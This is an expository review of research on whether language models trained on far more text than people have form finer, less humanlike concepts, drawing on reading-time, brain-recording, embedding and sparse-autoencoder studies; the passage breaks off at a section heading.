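Suppose a text begins "The sparrow hopped along the platform looking for", and a model gives "food" a probability of 1/2 as the next word, "crumbs" 1/8 and "grit" 1/1,024. Their surprisals are 1, 3 and 10 bits, since each halving of the probability adds one bit.

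People tend to read surprising words more slowly. The usual explanation is that readers use context to prepare for upcoming words, so a word they partly expected takes less work. If each bit of surprisal added 4 milliseconds (an invented figure), readers would spend 28 milliseconds longer on "grit" than on "crumbs".

When a model's surprisals rise and fall with people's reading times, the words that are hard for the model to predict are probably also hard for people to predict, which is why the BabyLM Challenge includes reading times among its tests. Researchers can also use surprisal to check whether a model's predictions become more or less like people's as its training data grows.

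### A peak at two billion tokens

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, tested eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained all eight on the same 300 billion tokens in the same order and saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. The models went through the text only about once, so later checkpoints had seen more distinct text.

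The reading times came from two collections. In one, 181 people read ten stories a word at a time, pressing a button to see each new word. In the other, 10 people read 67 newspaper editorials while an eye tracker recorded their eye movements. Oh and Schuler first predicted the reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and its position in the sentence. They then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the predictions improved.

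In both collections, surprisal from most of the models fitted reading times best after 1,000 training steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. At that stage, model size made no systematic difference to the fit. The fit got worse with further training, and by the end each larger model fitted reading times worse than the next smaller one.

The checkpoints on either side of the peak are at 512 and 2,000 steps, so the best fit could lie anywhere between about 1 and 4 billion tokens. Oh and Schuler also acknowledge that including word frequency among the simple facts might move the peak.

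The peak comes at about 1.6 billion words, which is 16 times the 100 million words a child has received by early adolescence and about 4 times Frank's upper limit for a heavy reader aged twenty. A model that has received as much language as a person is therefore not yet at its most humanlike. The most likely reason is that models learn less from each word. If so, the peak is roughly where models catch up with people, and the decline begins when they pass them.

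A model apparently needs a certain capacity to form humanlike expectations, and more capacity before further training makes them less humanlike. Oh and Schuler trained eight more models, the largest the size of the smallest Pythia model, and followed them for 10,000 training steps. Some of the smaller ones reached their best fit to readers later, at around 2,000 steps, and then stayed level instead of getting worse. The very smallest never matched readers as well as slightly larger ones did.

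### Rare words that models predict too well

Oh and Schuler's earlier paper, *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (2022), looked for the words responsible for larger models' poorer predictions of human reading times. They compared 17 models from three families and found that the reading times predicted from the larger models' surprisal were too short for nouns, adjectives and names. They suggested that large models memorise sequences of words and learn about specialist subjects from more text than any person could read.

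Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024) followed up with *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, which found that word frequency gives a simpler and more general explanation. They used 25 models from four families and added eye-tracking data from 14 people reading a novel by Agatha Christie and 84 people reading short passages. In each collection, they sorted the words into five groups by frequency and checked how the errors in predicted reading time changed with model size. Larger models predicted reading times less accurately mainly for the rarest fifth of the words, where the errors were also largest. People read these words slowly, but the larger models were relatively good at predicting the words themselves.

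In the sparrow example, a heavily trained model might raise the probability of "grit" from 1/1,024 to 1/16, which lowers its surprisal from 10 bits to 4. At 4 milliseconds per bit, the predicted delay compared with "crumbs" shrinks from 28 milliseconds to 4. If readers still take 28 milliseconds longer, the model predicts their reading times less accurately than before, even though it predicts the word better.

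Checkpoints of the Pythia models show that they mostly learned to predict common words in the first 256 training steps. By then they had received about 400 million words, as many as the heavy reader of twenty. From then until step 1,000, they got better at predicting rare words, and the predicted reading times for those words became more accurate. After that, the models kept getting better at rare words, but the predicted reading times became less accurate. This pattern appeared even though the calculations accounted for word frequency.

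Models of different sizes gave rare words similar surprisals until about 1,000 training steps, and the larger ones predicted them better from 2,000 steps onward. This is roughly what we would expect from the data limit and the memory limit. Extra capacity made little difference while examples were scarce but helped once they were plentiful.

Oh and colleagues also limited the models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens before each rare word. All the models then predicted the words less accurately, and the larger models' accuracy fell the most, so they had been relying more on distant context. But even with only 9 tokens, the larger models were more accurate than the smaller ones, so they had also learned stronger connections between nearby words. Oh and colleagues call what the models learned about rare words "superhumanly complex associations".

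This looks much like finer knowledge of rare cases. If a word occurs once in every 10 million words, the heavy reader has seen it about 40 times. In a Pythia model's training, it has appeared about 160 times by the peak and about 22,500 times by the end. With that many examples, a model could learn which kinds of sentence lead up to the word.

But a model can also predict a rare word without having a finer concept. Suppose a nature column says that a deep boom from the reeds revealed a bittern. A model might give "bittern" a high probability because it distinguishes several kinds of marsh bird by their calls, or because it memorised a phrase that nature columnists overuse, without learning anything else about bitterns. Surprisal, which is a single number for each word, would be the same in both cases. Names are an especially clear example, since completing a politician's surname adds nothing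 to anyone's concept of a politician.

Even where the model knows more than these readers, it may know no more than a specialist. A warden at a wetland reserve would probably expect "bittern" too. Researchers could test this by timing wardens and other people as they read the same columns. If the heavily trained models matched the wardens' reading times better than other people's, the gap would be a difference in expertise, which people can acquire.

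The effect of data alone is also less settled than the Pythia results suggest. Oh and colleagues note that the fit changed relatively little after about 8,000 steps, or 17 billion tokens. Most of the decline therefore came early, which gives little reason to expect it to continue in proportion across the trillions of tokens that developers now use. In the 2022 paper, OPT models trained on about 180 billion tokens predicted reading times better than GPT-2 models of similar size trained on about 15 billion, so more data doesn't always go with a worse fit. The two families learned from different text, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

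### Do reading times reflect what readers know?

*N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) proposes that reading times mostly track very simple statistics. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and n-gram surprisal measures how unexpected a word is based only on how often such sequences occur. For single words, it measures only how rare the word is. For pairs, it depends on how often the word follows the one before it, so "grit" is as surprising after "looking for" as after any other phrase ending in "for".

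Readers usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eyes need 110 to 150 milliseconds of preparation before they can jump. Michaelov and Levy calculate that a reader must begin preparing to leave a word no later than about 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous one. At that point the brain is often still activating the previous word's meaning, a process that produces an electrical response called the N400 between 300 and 500 milliseconds after the word appears, so the reader can't yet have fitted that word into the sentence. They conclude that the expectations affecting the eyes' next move must, at least some of the time, rest on an incomplete understanding of the context.

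If so, a model's surprisal should match reading times best when the model predicts much as a table of word-pair frequencies would. Earlier research had found that models learn the frequencies of single words first, then pairs, then triples. It also found that the Pythia models most resemble pair and triple statistics at around 1,000 training steps, which is also when Oh and Schuler found the best fit to reading times.

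Michaelov and Levy calculated n-gram surprisal from six bodies of text, ranging from tens of billions to trillions of tokens. Surprisal based on single words and word pairs correlated best with reading times, and the correlation fell as the sequences got longer. For longer sequences, it also tended to fall as the body of text grew, while for single words and pairs it if anything rose very slightly. More data therefore weakens a predictor's correlation with reading times only when the predictor uses it to learn about longer stretches of context.

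They then took checkpoints from three families of models. For each checkpoint, they measured how closely its surprisals matched n-gram surprisals and, separately, reading times in the Provo corpus (the short passages) and GECO (the Christie novel), and calculated how strongly the two measurements correlated across checkpoints. The table gives the results for first-pass time, which runs from when the eyes first land on a word until they first leave it.

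| Models and reading data | Single words | Word pairs | Word triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, Provo | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Pythia, GECO | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Open GPT-2, Provo | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Open GPT-2, GECO | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemstone, Provo | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Gemstone, GECO | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 do not show that one measurement affects the other, because both rise early in training and fall later, and any two quantities with that history will correlate strongly. The similar results from three families make a coincidence less likely. Michaelov and Levy also cite several experiments in which a model fit reading times better after researchers restricted its context or memory, or made it favour recent words. Those experiments are better evidence of cause because the researchers changed how much context the model could use.

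This account is incomplete. The timing argument concerns eye movements, but Oh and Schuler found the same decline when people pressed a button for each word. At their best, the neural models also correlate slightly better with reading times than the n-gram counts do. Michaelov and Levy suggest that the models may estimate rare sequences better, or may capture something else that affects eye movements, such as whether nearby words are related in meaning. They don't claim that n-grams account for every effect of context on reading, or that people can't use more complex patterns.

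On this account, we can learn little about concepts from the decline. The warden might know that a boom from the reeds means a bittern, and her eyes might still linger on the word because they had to move before that knowledge could help. Her reading time would look like a novice's, so a model that used the same knowledge without time pressure would look less human than it is.

Michaelov and Levy cite work in which stronger models trained on more data predicted the N400 better, which gives some support to this view. As the data budget grows, a model's surprisals can get worse at predicting how long people look at words but better at predicting how their brains respond. The claim that more data makes a model's predictions less human-like holds for reading times, but may not hold for people's expectations in general.

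Both explanations could be partly right. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that models now predict the next word better than people do, which suggests that a gap in knowledge or skill would remain even if readers had more time. Reading times can't show whether people lack the relevant knowledge or just don't have time to use it.

### Brain recordings at different data budgets

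Brain studies use a model's internal activity instead of its surprisal, which shows a little more directly how the model represents what it reads. People read or listen to sentences while a scanner records activity in many small regions of the brain. Researchers feed a model the same sentences and find the weighted combination of its internal units that best predicts each region's response. They then test the weights on sentences they held back, and call the correlation between predicted and recorded responses brain alignment.

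Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, asked whether a model needs more text than a person encounters to predict brain responses well. They trained copies of GPT-2 on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and tested them on two brain-scanning experiments with nine people each. The copy trained on 100 million words, which they take as the amount a child receives in the first ten years, predicted the responses about as well as the fully trained GPT-2. The copies trained on 1 million and 10 million words did significantly worse.

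However, the copy trained on 100 million words had gone through its text about 14 times, for a total of 1.87 billion tokens. In a second experiment, the same team followed a GPT-2 model as it trained on a much larger collection of text. After 105 million tokens, almost none of them repeated, the model was still significantly worse than the fully trained version. It had caught up by the next checkpoint, at a little over a billion tokens. A child-sized amount of text therefore seems to be enough only if the model trains on it many times. A model with a different design, which fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one, fell short at 100 million words even with repetition.

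Alignment dropped slightly between about 10 billion and 105 billion tokens. Hosseini and colleagues caution that their scanner may have been too crude to detect further improvement, because each measurement averages the activity of a few hundred thousand neurons over several seconds.

AlKhamissi and colleagues examined training in more detail, using 34 checkpoints from each of eight Pythia models and brain recordings from five datasets. The models' alignment with the brain recordings barely changed for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply to a peak at around 8 billion, and then levelled off for the remaining 290 billion or so. Some models peaked nearer 2 billion tokens, and some declined a little after their peak. Eight billion tokens are about 6 billion words, or 60 times what a child receives by early adolescence.

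They also held back whole topics when testing, so a model couldn't benefit from being fitted to other sentences in the same passage. This roughly halved the trained models' scores on the sentences that Hosseini and colleagues used. Untrained models still reached about half the alignment of trained ones, so part of any score comes from a model's architecture rather than its training data.

Brain alignment rose in step with the models' grammar, which had nearly stopped improving by about 4 billion tokens. It followed world knowledge and reasoning less closely, and these kept improving after alignment stopped rising. For the first 2 billion tokens, checkpoints with better brain alignment also matched reading times better. This link later weakened, and in the larger models it reversed. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that models which surpass people at prediction rely on different mechanisms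 from human readers. That conclusion goes beyond their results, which could also occur if the mechanisms were similar but reading times stopped reflecting them.

The models largely kept the alignment they had gained with the human language network, a set of mostly left-sided brain areas that respond specifically to language. They "outgrow" this network, as the paper's subtitle puts it, by adding world knowledge and reasoning, which people seem to handle mostly in other parts of the brain. Recordings from the language network would therefore be a poor place to look for a finer concept of a sparrow, whether in a person or in a comparison between a person and a model.

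Results from a study with a larger data budget are consistent with this. In *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) compared the language model OLMo-2, at stages of training from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens, with brain scans of 49 people listening to *The Little Prince*. Partway through training, the model abruptly became better at predicting activity in the left side of the brain than in the right. This change coincided with the model mastering grammar and starting to write well-formed sentences, but not with its progress in arithmetic, science questions or common sense. The pattern also appeared in two Pythia models, and with French and Chinese listeners.

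*Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) examines which languages a model's training text is in, rather than how much text it needs. It compares two models of the same size and design, one trained mostly on English and the other mostly on Chinese. On a scale where 1 is the best score the brain recordings allow, the English-trained model scored 0.85 with English listeners and 0.50 with Chinese listeners. The Chinese-trained model scored 0.59 with English listeners and 0.85 with Chinese listeners.

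Guo and colleagues studied only three languages, each recorded at a different institution, so they can conclude little about languages in general. But their result suggests caution when comparing models trained on different amounts and kinds of text, such as GPT-2 and OPT.

### What the alignment scores can detect

A model can have a high alignment score even if its concepts are much finer than people's. The score reflects only the weighted combination of the model's units that best predicts brain responses. If a model distinguished station sparrows from park sparrows and the listeners didn't, the weights on that distinction could be close to zero and the score would hardly change. So the steady alignment after 8 billion tokens is not evidence that models' concepts stopped getting finer.

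The test sentences also differ too much in topic to show how finely a model divides concepts. Hosseini and colleagues used 627 sentences, many from encyclopedia-style passages on topics such as professions, clothing and musical instruments. A model could score well by distinguishing a sentence about a clarinet from one about a coat. Testing whether it distinguishes between clarinets more finely than people do would require many sentences about nearly identical clarinets, and brain recordings precise enough to separate the responses.

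Hosseini and colleagues also tried to predict reading times for the button-press stories from GPT-2's internal activity instead of its surprisal. These predictions did not get significantly worse between about 1 billion and 105 billion training tokens. This is weak evidence, because untrained models also did well on the test. But a heavily trained model might keep the information needed to predict human reading times even as its surprisals become worse at predicting them.

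None of these experiments involved a distinction that people couldn't follow. The texts were stories, editorials, encyclopedia-style passages and two well-known books, all written for people to read. The rare words that the models predicted too well were ordinary English words that took people a fraction of a second longer to read.

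## How fine the concepts inside trained models are

When a model processes a word, each layer represents the word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers call the list for a single word an embedding, and words the model treats alike tend to have similar embeddings. Researchers can record all these numbers, so they can look for a model's concepts directly instead of inferring them from its predictions.

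### Are models' categories coarser than people's?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 models with people and concluded that the models compress categories more than people do and miss finer distinctions. They used 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, fruit and birds, from three 1970s psychology studies in which people rated how well each item fitted its category. For example, people rated an orange as a typical fruit and a squash as a much less typical one.

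Shani and colleagues put each item in a short sentence, such as "This is a chair", and recorded its embedding. They then sorted the embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories, using k-means, a procedure for keeping each item close to the centre of its group. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the human categories and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, with only 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models a hundred times larger.

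The models did worse on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category, such as "robin" to "bird". If the embeddings match people's sense of typicality, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. BERT-large's similarities had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.38 on the smallest set, which had 48 items, and 0.25 to 0.28 on the two larger sets. Most models that predict the next word scored below 0.15. Word2Vec, a much simpler method from 2013, scored 0.35 to 0.44.

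To measure compression, they gave each grouping a score made up of two parts:

score = complexity + spread

complexity = log₂(number of items) − average over items of log₂(size of the item's group)

Complexity is the number of bits of information an item's group gives about which item it is. If 552 items fall into ten equal groups, the complexity is log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. Spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. Shani and colleagues treat a low total of complexity and spread as an efficient compromise between having few groups and having tight ones. The models' groups had a lower total than the human categories at every number of groups the researchers tried.

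The design of this comparison favours the models. It measures all distances in the model's own embeddings, and k-means searches for the groups with the smallest spread in those embeddings. People formed the human categories without seeing the embeddings, so those categories would almost inevitably have more spread. A second model's groups would probably also have more spread than the first model's when measured in the first model's embeddings. The models may still compress more than people do, but their lower scores are weak evidence of it.

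The agreement test also can't detect concepts finer than the human categories. If a model has to divide 552 items into ten groups, the complexity can't exceed 3.3 bits, even if the model can tell every item apart. Asking for 50 groups would allow finer concepts, but the researcher would still choose how fine they are. The items are mostly everyday nouns such as "robin", so the test can't show whether a model distinguishes one population of robins from another.

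The sentence "This is a robin" also gives the model no reason to use a finer distinction. Shani and colleagues tried eight sentence templates on eight models and found that their chosen template gave fairly stable results. But all eight templates were short, general phrases that fit almost any noun. A model might distinguish robins that defend a garden in winter from robins that migrate, but use the distinction only when a text is about one or the other.

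The typicality result is better evidence that the models lack something, because people do make these distinctions within a category. But a model could store them outside the distance between two embeddings. The layers that separated categories best generally had weaker correlations with typicality than the input layer, so the result depends on which layer researchers measure. A low correlation can also mean that a model grades birds differently from people, but no more coarsely. For example, a zoologist might think a penguin is as good an example of a bird as a robin without having a coarser concept of birds.

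Some of the agreement figures also need checking. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings, which represent words before the model uses any context. But in the appendix table of static scores for individual models, the highest is 0.29 and most are below 0.1. The table also includes negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so the table may be wrong rather than the text. Nobody seems to have published a critique of the study or repeated it without fixing the number of groups.

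Shani and colleagues tested OLMo-7B at 57 checkpoints, from about 4 billion training tokens to 2.5 trillion. The model's agreement with human categories rose to about 0.45 over the first 100,000 training steps, or roughly 450 billion tokens, and then improved slowly. Training on several hundred times as much data therefore didn't make the model's broad categories less human. The model might have learned finer distinctions within those categories, but the test couldn't detect them.

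Shani and colleagues also translated the items into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian. The models' representations looked more compressed in all four languages than in English, especially in smaller models, which they attribute to the smaller amount of training text in those languages. We would expect this if a shortage of data makes concepts coarser, but the translations came from Google Translate and the compression measure has the same weaknesses as before.

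### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder lets researchers look for a model's distinctions without starting from human categories. It rewrites the model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. A model seems to represent more features than a layer has numbers, which researchers call superposition. Each number then contributes to many features, so it is hard to interpret by itself.

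For example, a layer of the largest Pythia model represents each token with 5,120 numbers. A sparse autoencoder's encoder uses these numbers to calculate a score for each of its features. In one common design, it keeps a fixed number of the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder has a pattern of 5,120 numbers for each feature. It multiplies each pattern by the feature's score and adds the results to approximate the original numbers.

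Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this approximation as close as possible. Nobody specifies what the features should mean, so researchers interpret a feature afterwards by reading the passages where it scores highest. If those passages are all about small birds, they might label it "small bird". The approximation for a sentence about a sparrow at a station might combine that feature with others for railways and the past tense.

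Researchers at Anthropic did much to popularise the method. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al., 2023) applied it to a very small language model, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with lists of up to 34 million features. The second paper found that rarer concepts needed longer lists. Sonnet could name every London borough, but the longest list had features for only about 60% of them.

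The missing boroughs show that a model can contain information about something that has no feature of its own on the list. A sparse autoencoder also has a memory limit. One with room for 16,384 features will usually approximate the activations best by using them for things that come up often in the text. A rare concept will get its own feature only if the list is long enough, but the length of the list doesn't change what information the model contains.

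### Splitting features without changing the model

Feature splitting occurs when a longer list of features replaces one feature with several narrower ones. *A is for Absorption* (2024) gives an example from Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma models. The paper tests how well a simple classifier using only a few features can tell which words begin with a given letter. For L, two features worked much better than one, which suggests that the concept had split in two. One might respond to capital letters and the other to small ones, for instance. For N, the second feature made little difference.

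A split like this changes the researcher's list of features but not the model, so it isn't evidence that the model has a finer concept. One team might find a single feature for sparrows with a list of 16,384 features, and another might find 20 in the same model with a list of a million.

A longer list can also add new information. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, took features from a longer list and inserted them into a shorter one. Some improved the approximation because they captured information that the shorter list had missed. Others carried mostly the same information as features already on the shorter list. A longer list therefore mixes new information with redescriptions of old information, and counting its features doesn't show how much there is of each.

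Leask and colleagues also tested whether the features on a long list are basic units. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature patterns of the first and found that many features break down into combinations of simpler ones. For example, a feature for Einstein splits into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They conclude that sparse autoencoders don't find canonical units (a unique and complete list of a model's smallest features), and suggest either looking for them another way or choosing a list length that suits the task.

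A model can represent more concepts than there are features on a list, because it can combine features. Twenty features, each present or absent, give about a million combinations. A model might have no separate feature for the sparrows at one station but still represent them by combining "sparrow" with features for the town and the railway. It would have a finer concept in practice if it treated those sparrows differently from others.

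*Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) offers some evidence that models do build narrower categories in this way. It tested Gemma 2 2B on the biological classification of 26 animals. The features that mattered for identifying an animal's class, such as mammals, were generally a subset of those for its order, which is narrower. The order's features were in turn a subset of those for its family, which is narrower still. Grouping the animals by shared features reproduced their classes very accurately, but there were some notable errors in the orders and families. The model also got some of the classification questions wrong, and the paper presents the animal findings as a supplementary result.

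Long lists can also make a model's concepts look stranger than they are. If a list includes both "bird" and "sparrow", the sparse autoencoder can include the information that a sparrow is a bird in the "sparrow" feature and leave "bird" off whenever a sparrow appears. This is called feature absorption, and it helps the autoencoder stay within its limit on active features by using one instead of two. A researcher might then think the model has an odd concept of "birds except sparrows", when the tool created the exception. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in longer lists and in those that use fewer features at a time, so the lists with the narrowest features may also be the most misleading.

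Even two feature lists of the same length can differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2 with identical settings except for their random starting points. Each had 16,384 features and kept 64 for each token. As the training text grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of features that seldom reappeared in other runs fell at first, then levelled off above zero. A feature that appears in only one run may be an accident of that run rather than a concept the model uses.

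Researchers can avoid some of these problems by testing a distinction directly. For example, they can collect sentences about house sparrows and tree sparrows and check whether a simple classifier can use the model's activations to tell which bird a sentence is about. They can then alter the activations to see whether the model's answers change. But they have to think of the distinction first. Sparse autoencoders can suggest distinctions nobody has thought of, although the number they find is a poor measure of how many the model has.

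### Following one model as its data grows

The most direct way to test whether more data gives a model finer concepts would be to examine the same model at several data budgets. Training a separate sparse autoencoder at each stage makes this difficult, because each autoencoder has its own list of features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) notes that matching features between lists is error-prone, since even two lists for the same model contain partly different features.

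Several teams have therefore used crosscoders, which learn a single list of features for all the checkpoints being compared. Each feature has a separate pattern at each checkpoint, and the size of the pattern shows how strongly the feature is present there. A feature whose pattern is close to zero until step 5,000 probably formed around then.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, using 32 snapshots each of two Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the untrained models, but most of the others began to form at around 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens. Before then, the models mostly learned how often single words and word pairs occur. The models' fit to reading times starts to decline at about the same point, so the decline happens while most of these features are still developing.

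Features that responded to the previous token mostly appeared between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that recognised repeated sequences or depended on a wider context mostly appeared later, between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or after about 21 to 210 billion tokens. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. Features that peaked later tended to be rated more complex, but the correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the ratings.

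Complexity is also different from granularity. A feature that recognises the second half of any comparison could be complex but apply to thousands of subjects, while a feature for one politician's surname would be simple but very narrow. The results show that models keep forming features long after they have received as much language as a person receives, but they don't show that the later features make finer distinctions.

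Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, found some change in the opposite direction. They compared checkpoints of models with about 1 billion parameters, including Pythia and OLMo, and looked for features that helped the models make verbs agree with their subjects. They estimated how much removing each feature would change the model's preference for the correct verb, and compared the size of this effect across checkpoints.

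After 1 billion tokens of training, Pythia relied partly on features for word fragments, such as the "-ans" in "vans" and the "-ists" in "elitists". By 4 billion, it had a feature for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance", had most of their effect at the last checkpoint, after 286 billion tokens. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that models gradually combine features tied to particular tokens or languages into more general ones.

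At least for grammar, more data can lead a model to form broader groups. Abstraction should produce such groups, because the correct verb form depends on whether the noun is plural, not on which noun it is. But a model could form broad groups for subject–verb agreement and still learn to distinguish a hundred kinds of sparrow. Bayazit and colleagues looked only at the ten most helpful features at each checkpoint, so they would have missed those distinctions.

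Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, studied when features for academic subjects appear during training. They fed 26,074 exam questions to the largest Pythia model at 25 checkpoints and tracked features found at the last one. Less than 3% of these features were active during the first 1,000 steps, but over 99% were active by the end. Features for physics, mathematics and law appeared before those for history, biology and chemistry.

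They chose a short list of 512 features because they wanted to study broad subjects. Labels such as "Economic Growth Factors" and "Newton's Laws Applications" are too broad to show whether the model later divided those subjects more finely. Using the last checkpoint's list may also have understated what the early model had learned. Ge and colleagues found that most features changed direction sharply at around 1,000 steps, so the early model could have represented the same concept with a different pattern.

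The table shows how much data each team compared and how long a list it chose.

| Study | Models | Training data compared | Features on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million parameters | 0 to 300 billion tokens | 98,304 |
| Ge and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion parameters | 0 to 300 billion tokens | 32,768 |
| Bayazit and colleagues | Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 128 million to 286 billion tokens | 16,384 |
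| Bayazit and colleagues | OLMo, 1 billion parameters | 2 billion to 3 trillion tokens | 16,384 |
| Sawmya and colleagues | Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0 to 300 billion tokens | 512 |

In the study by Ge and colleagues, the smaller model's list of features was three times as long as the larger model's. If the number of features measured how fine a model's concepts are, the smaller model would have much finer concepts.

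Comparing checkpoints of one model keeps its size the same, so these studies separate the effect of training from the effect of storage. They don't fully separate the amount of data from the number of training steps, because each step uses mostly new text. Researchers could separate them by training two copies of a model for the same number of steps, one on a small text repeated many times and the other on text that is always new. None of these studies does this or measures how finely a model divides a subject as its data budget grows.

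*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) describes an experiment that could become such a test. The experiment further trained OLMo 2 1B on text about invented things whose properties followed a tree of categories, with broad ones dividing into narrower ones. The text never described the tree, so the model could infer it only from which things shared which properties. The model's embeddings came to reflect the tree at more than one level. When later training no longer supported the categories, the model lost them.

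The paper repeated the experiments with three sets of invented words, so the result is unlikely to depend on the words chosen. The paper is good evidence that a model can form narrower categories from patterns in data. It doesn't show how much data a model needs to learn each level, but a similar experiment could. Researchers could build a tree with ten levels, train copies of a model on different amounts of text, and record the deepest level each copy recovers. They would know the right answer in advance and wouldn't have to choose the length of a feature list.

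The copies trained on less data might recover only the upper levels, since networks tend to learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) reports this order for categories of meaning in language models. But a model could also stop at the sixth level no matter how much data it received, for example because it lacked the storage for more or because the lower levels hardly improved its predictions.

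### Do models converge on people's concepts?

If different models make the same fine distinctions, those distinctions are more likely to reflect something real. The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, suggests that models will increasingly make the same distinctions. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the hypothesis that models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and improve, even when they have different designs or one learns from text and another from images. Huh and colleagues think the models are converging on a representation of the world's underlying statistical structure.

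Researchers can compare two models by giving them the same items and checking how many of each item's nearest neighbours the models share. Suppose we find the ten photographs nearest to a photograph of a sparrow in an image model, and the ten captions nearest to that photograph's caption in a language model. If seven of the ten captions belong to the ten photographs, the overlap for that item is 70%. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items, including whether birds are as far from furniture in one model as in the other.

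*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, questions how much of the apparent convergence is real. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) summarises their finding that larger models can get higher similarity scores partly because of how researchers calculate them. For example, researchers may compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 chances of a good match, while two 48-layer models have 2,304.

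Gröger and colleagues estimated the scores that would occur by chance by shuffling the items, so that a sparrow in one model might be paired with a sofa in the other. After they corrected for chance, similarity in the overall arrangement, including how far apart items were, mostly stopped increasing with model size. Larger models still had more nearest neighbours in common.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself may have removed the trend. They show that this can happen when researchers apply the correction to the best score across many layers. They agree that the evidence for the original hypothesis came mainly from nearest neighbours, and conclude that whether the overall arrangement converges is still an open question.

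Agreement between models about nearest neighbours shows agreement about fine distinctions only if the items are similar enough. In a collection of a thousand varied photographs, the nearest neighbours of a sparrow might be a pigeon, a duck and a hen. Two models could agree on all three even if neither could tell a house sparrow from a tree sparrow. Researchers would need thousands of photographs of sparrows to find out whether the models agreed at that level.

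Even if all models learned the same concepts, those concepts wouldn't necessarily match people's. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a shared statistical account of whatever produces their observations. Language models are trained on many of the same web pages, and most of them learn by predicting the next word. A person learns from a single lifetime of experience and uses what they learn for other purposes. Two models trained on trillions of tokens might therefore both represent a faint difference that a person would never have enough examples to notice.

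*Brain-Language Model Alignment* treats convergence with people as a hypothesis that needs its own test. It examines whether the factors thought to make models more alike, such as size and training, also make them more like the brain. The brain recordings and reading times discussed earlier suggest that this happens only up to a point. After that, a model can keep improving without becoming more like people by those measures, but this doesn't mean its concepts have become alien.

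Agreement between models could still help researchers decide which fine distinctions to take seriously. If two models trained on separate collections of birdwatchers' records both distinguished the station sparrows from the park sparrows, the distinction would be less likely to be an accident of one model or one feature list. It could still come from a mistake in both collections, such as a popular but false belief about station birds.

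## Whether people can learn distinctions finer than their own

People might be able to learn a distinction that nobody makes today. Some distinctions could be too hard for them to learn because the difference is too small to perceive or the rule combines too many conditions to hold in mind. Others could each be easy to learn, but too numerous for anyone to have time to survey them all.

A language model mostly reads what people and their instruments have recorded, so more text does little to reveal differences that people can't perceive. If two kinds of warbler differed only in notes too high for human ears, a trillion words by birdwatchers without recording equipment would not contain the difference. Text can contain patterns that its writers never noticed, such as habits of punctuation, but readers can see a comma once someone points to it. People may likewise overlook the two-point difference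 in tameness between station sparrows and park sparrows, but anyone can see whether a bird takes a crumb.

More data can support rules with more conditions. If each yes-or-no condition divides the cases in half, 17 conditions divide them into 131,072 groups. Llama 3's data budget is 112,500 times a child's, so it would support about 17 more conditions with nearly as many examples per group. But the world may contain few such rules worth knowing. A model would also need to store what happens in each group, unless a shorter rule covered them all.

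The most direct effect of more data is that a model learns more distinctions, because it sees enough examples of rarer things to tell them apart. Each distinction might be no harder to understand than the difference between two kinds of lease, but there could be millions of them.

### Discovering a cut-off and being taught it

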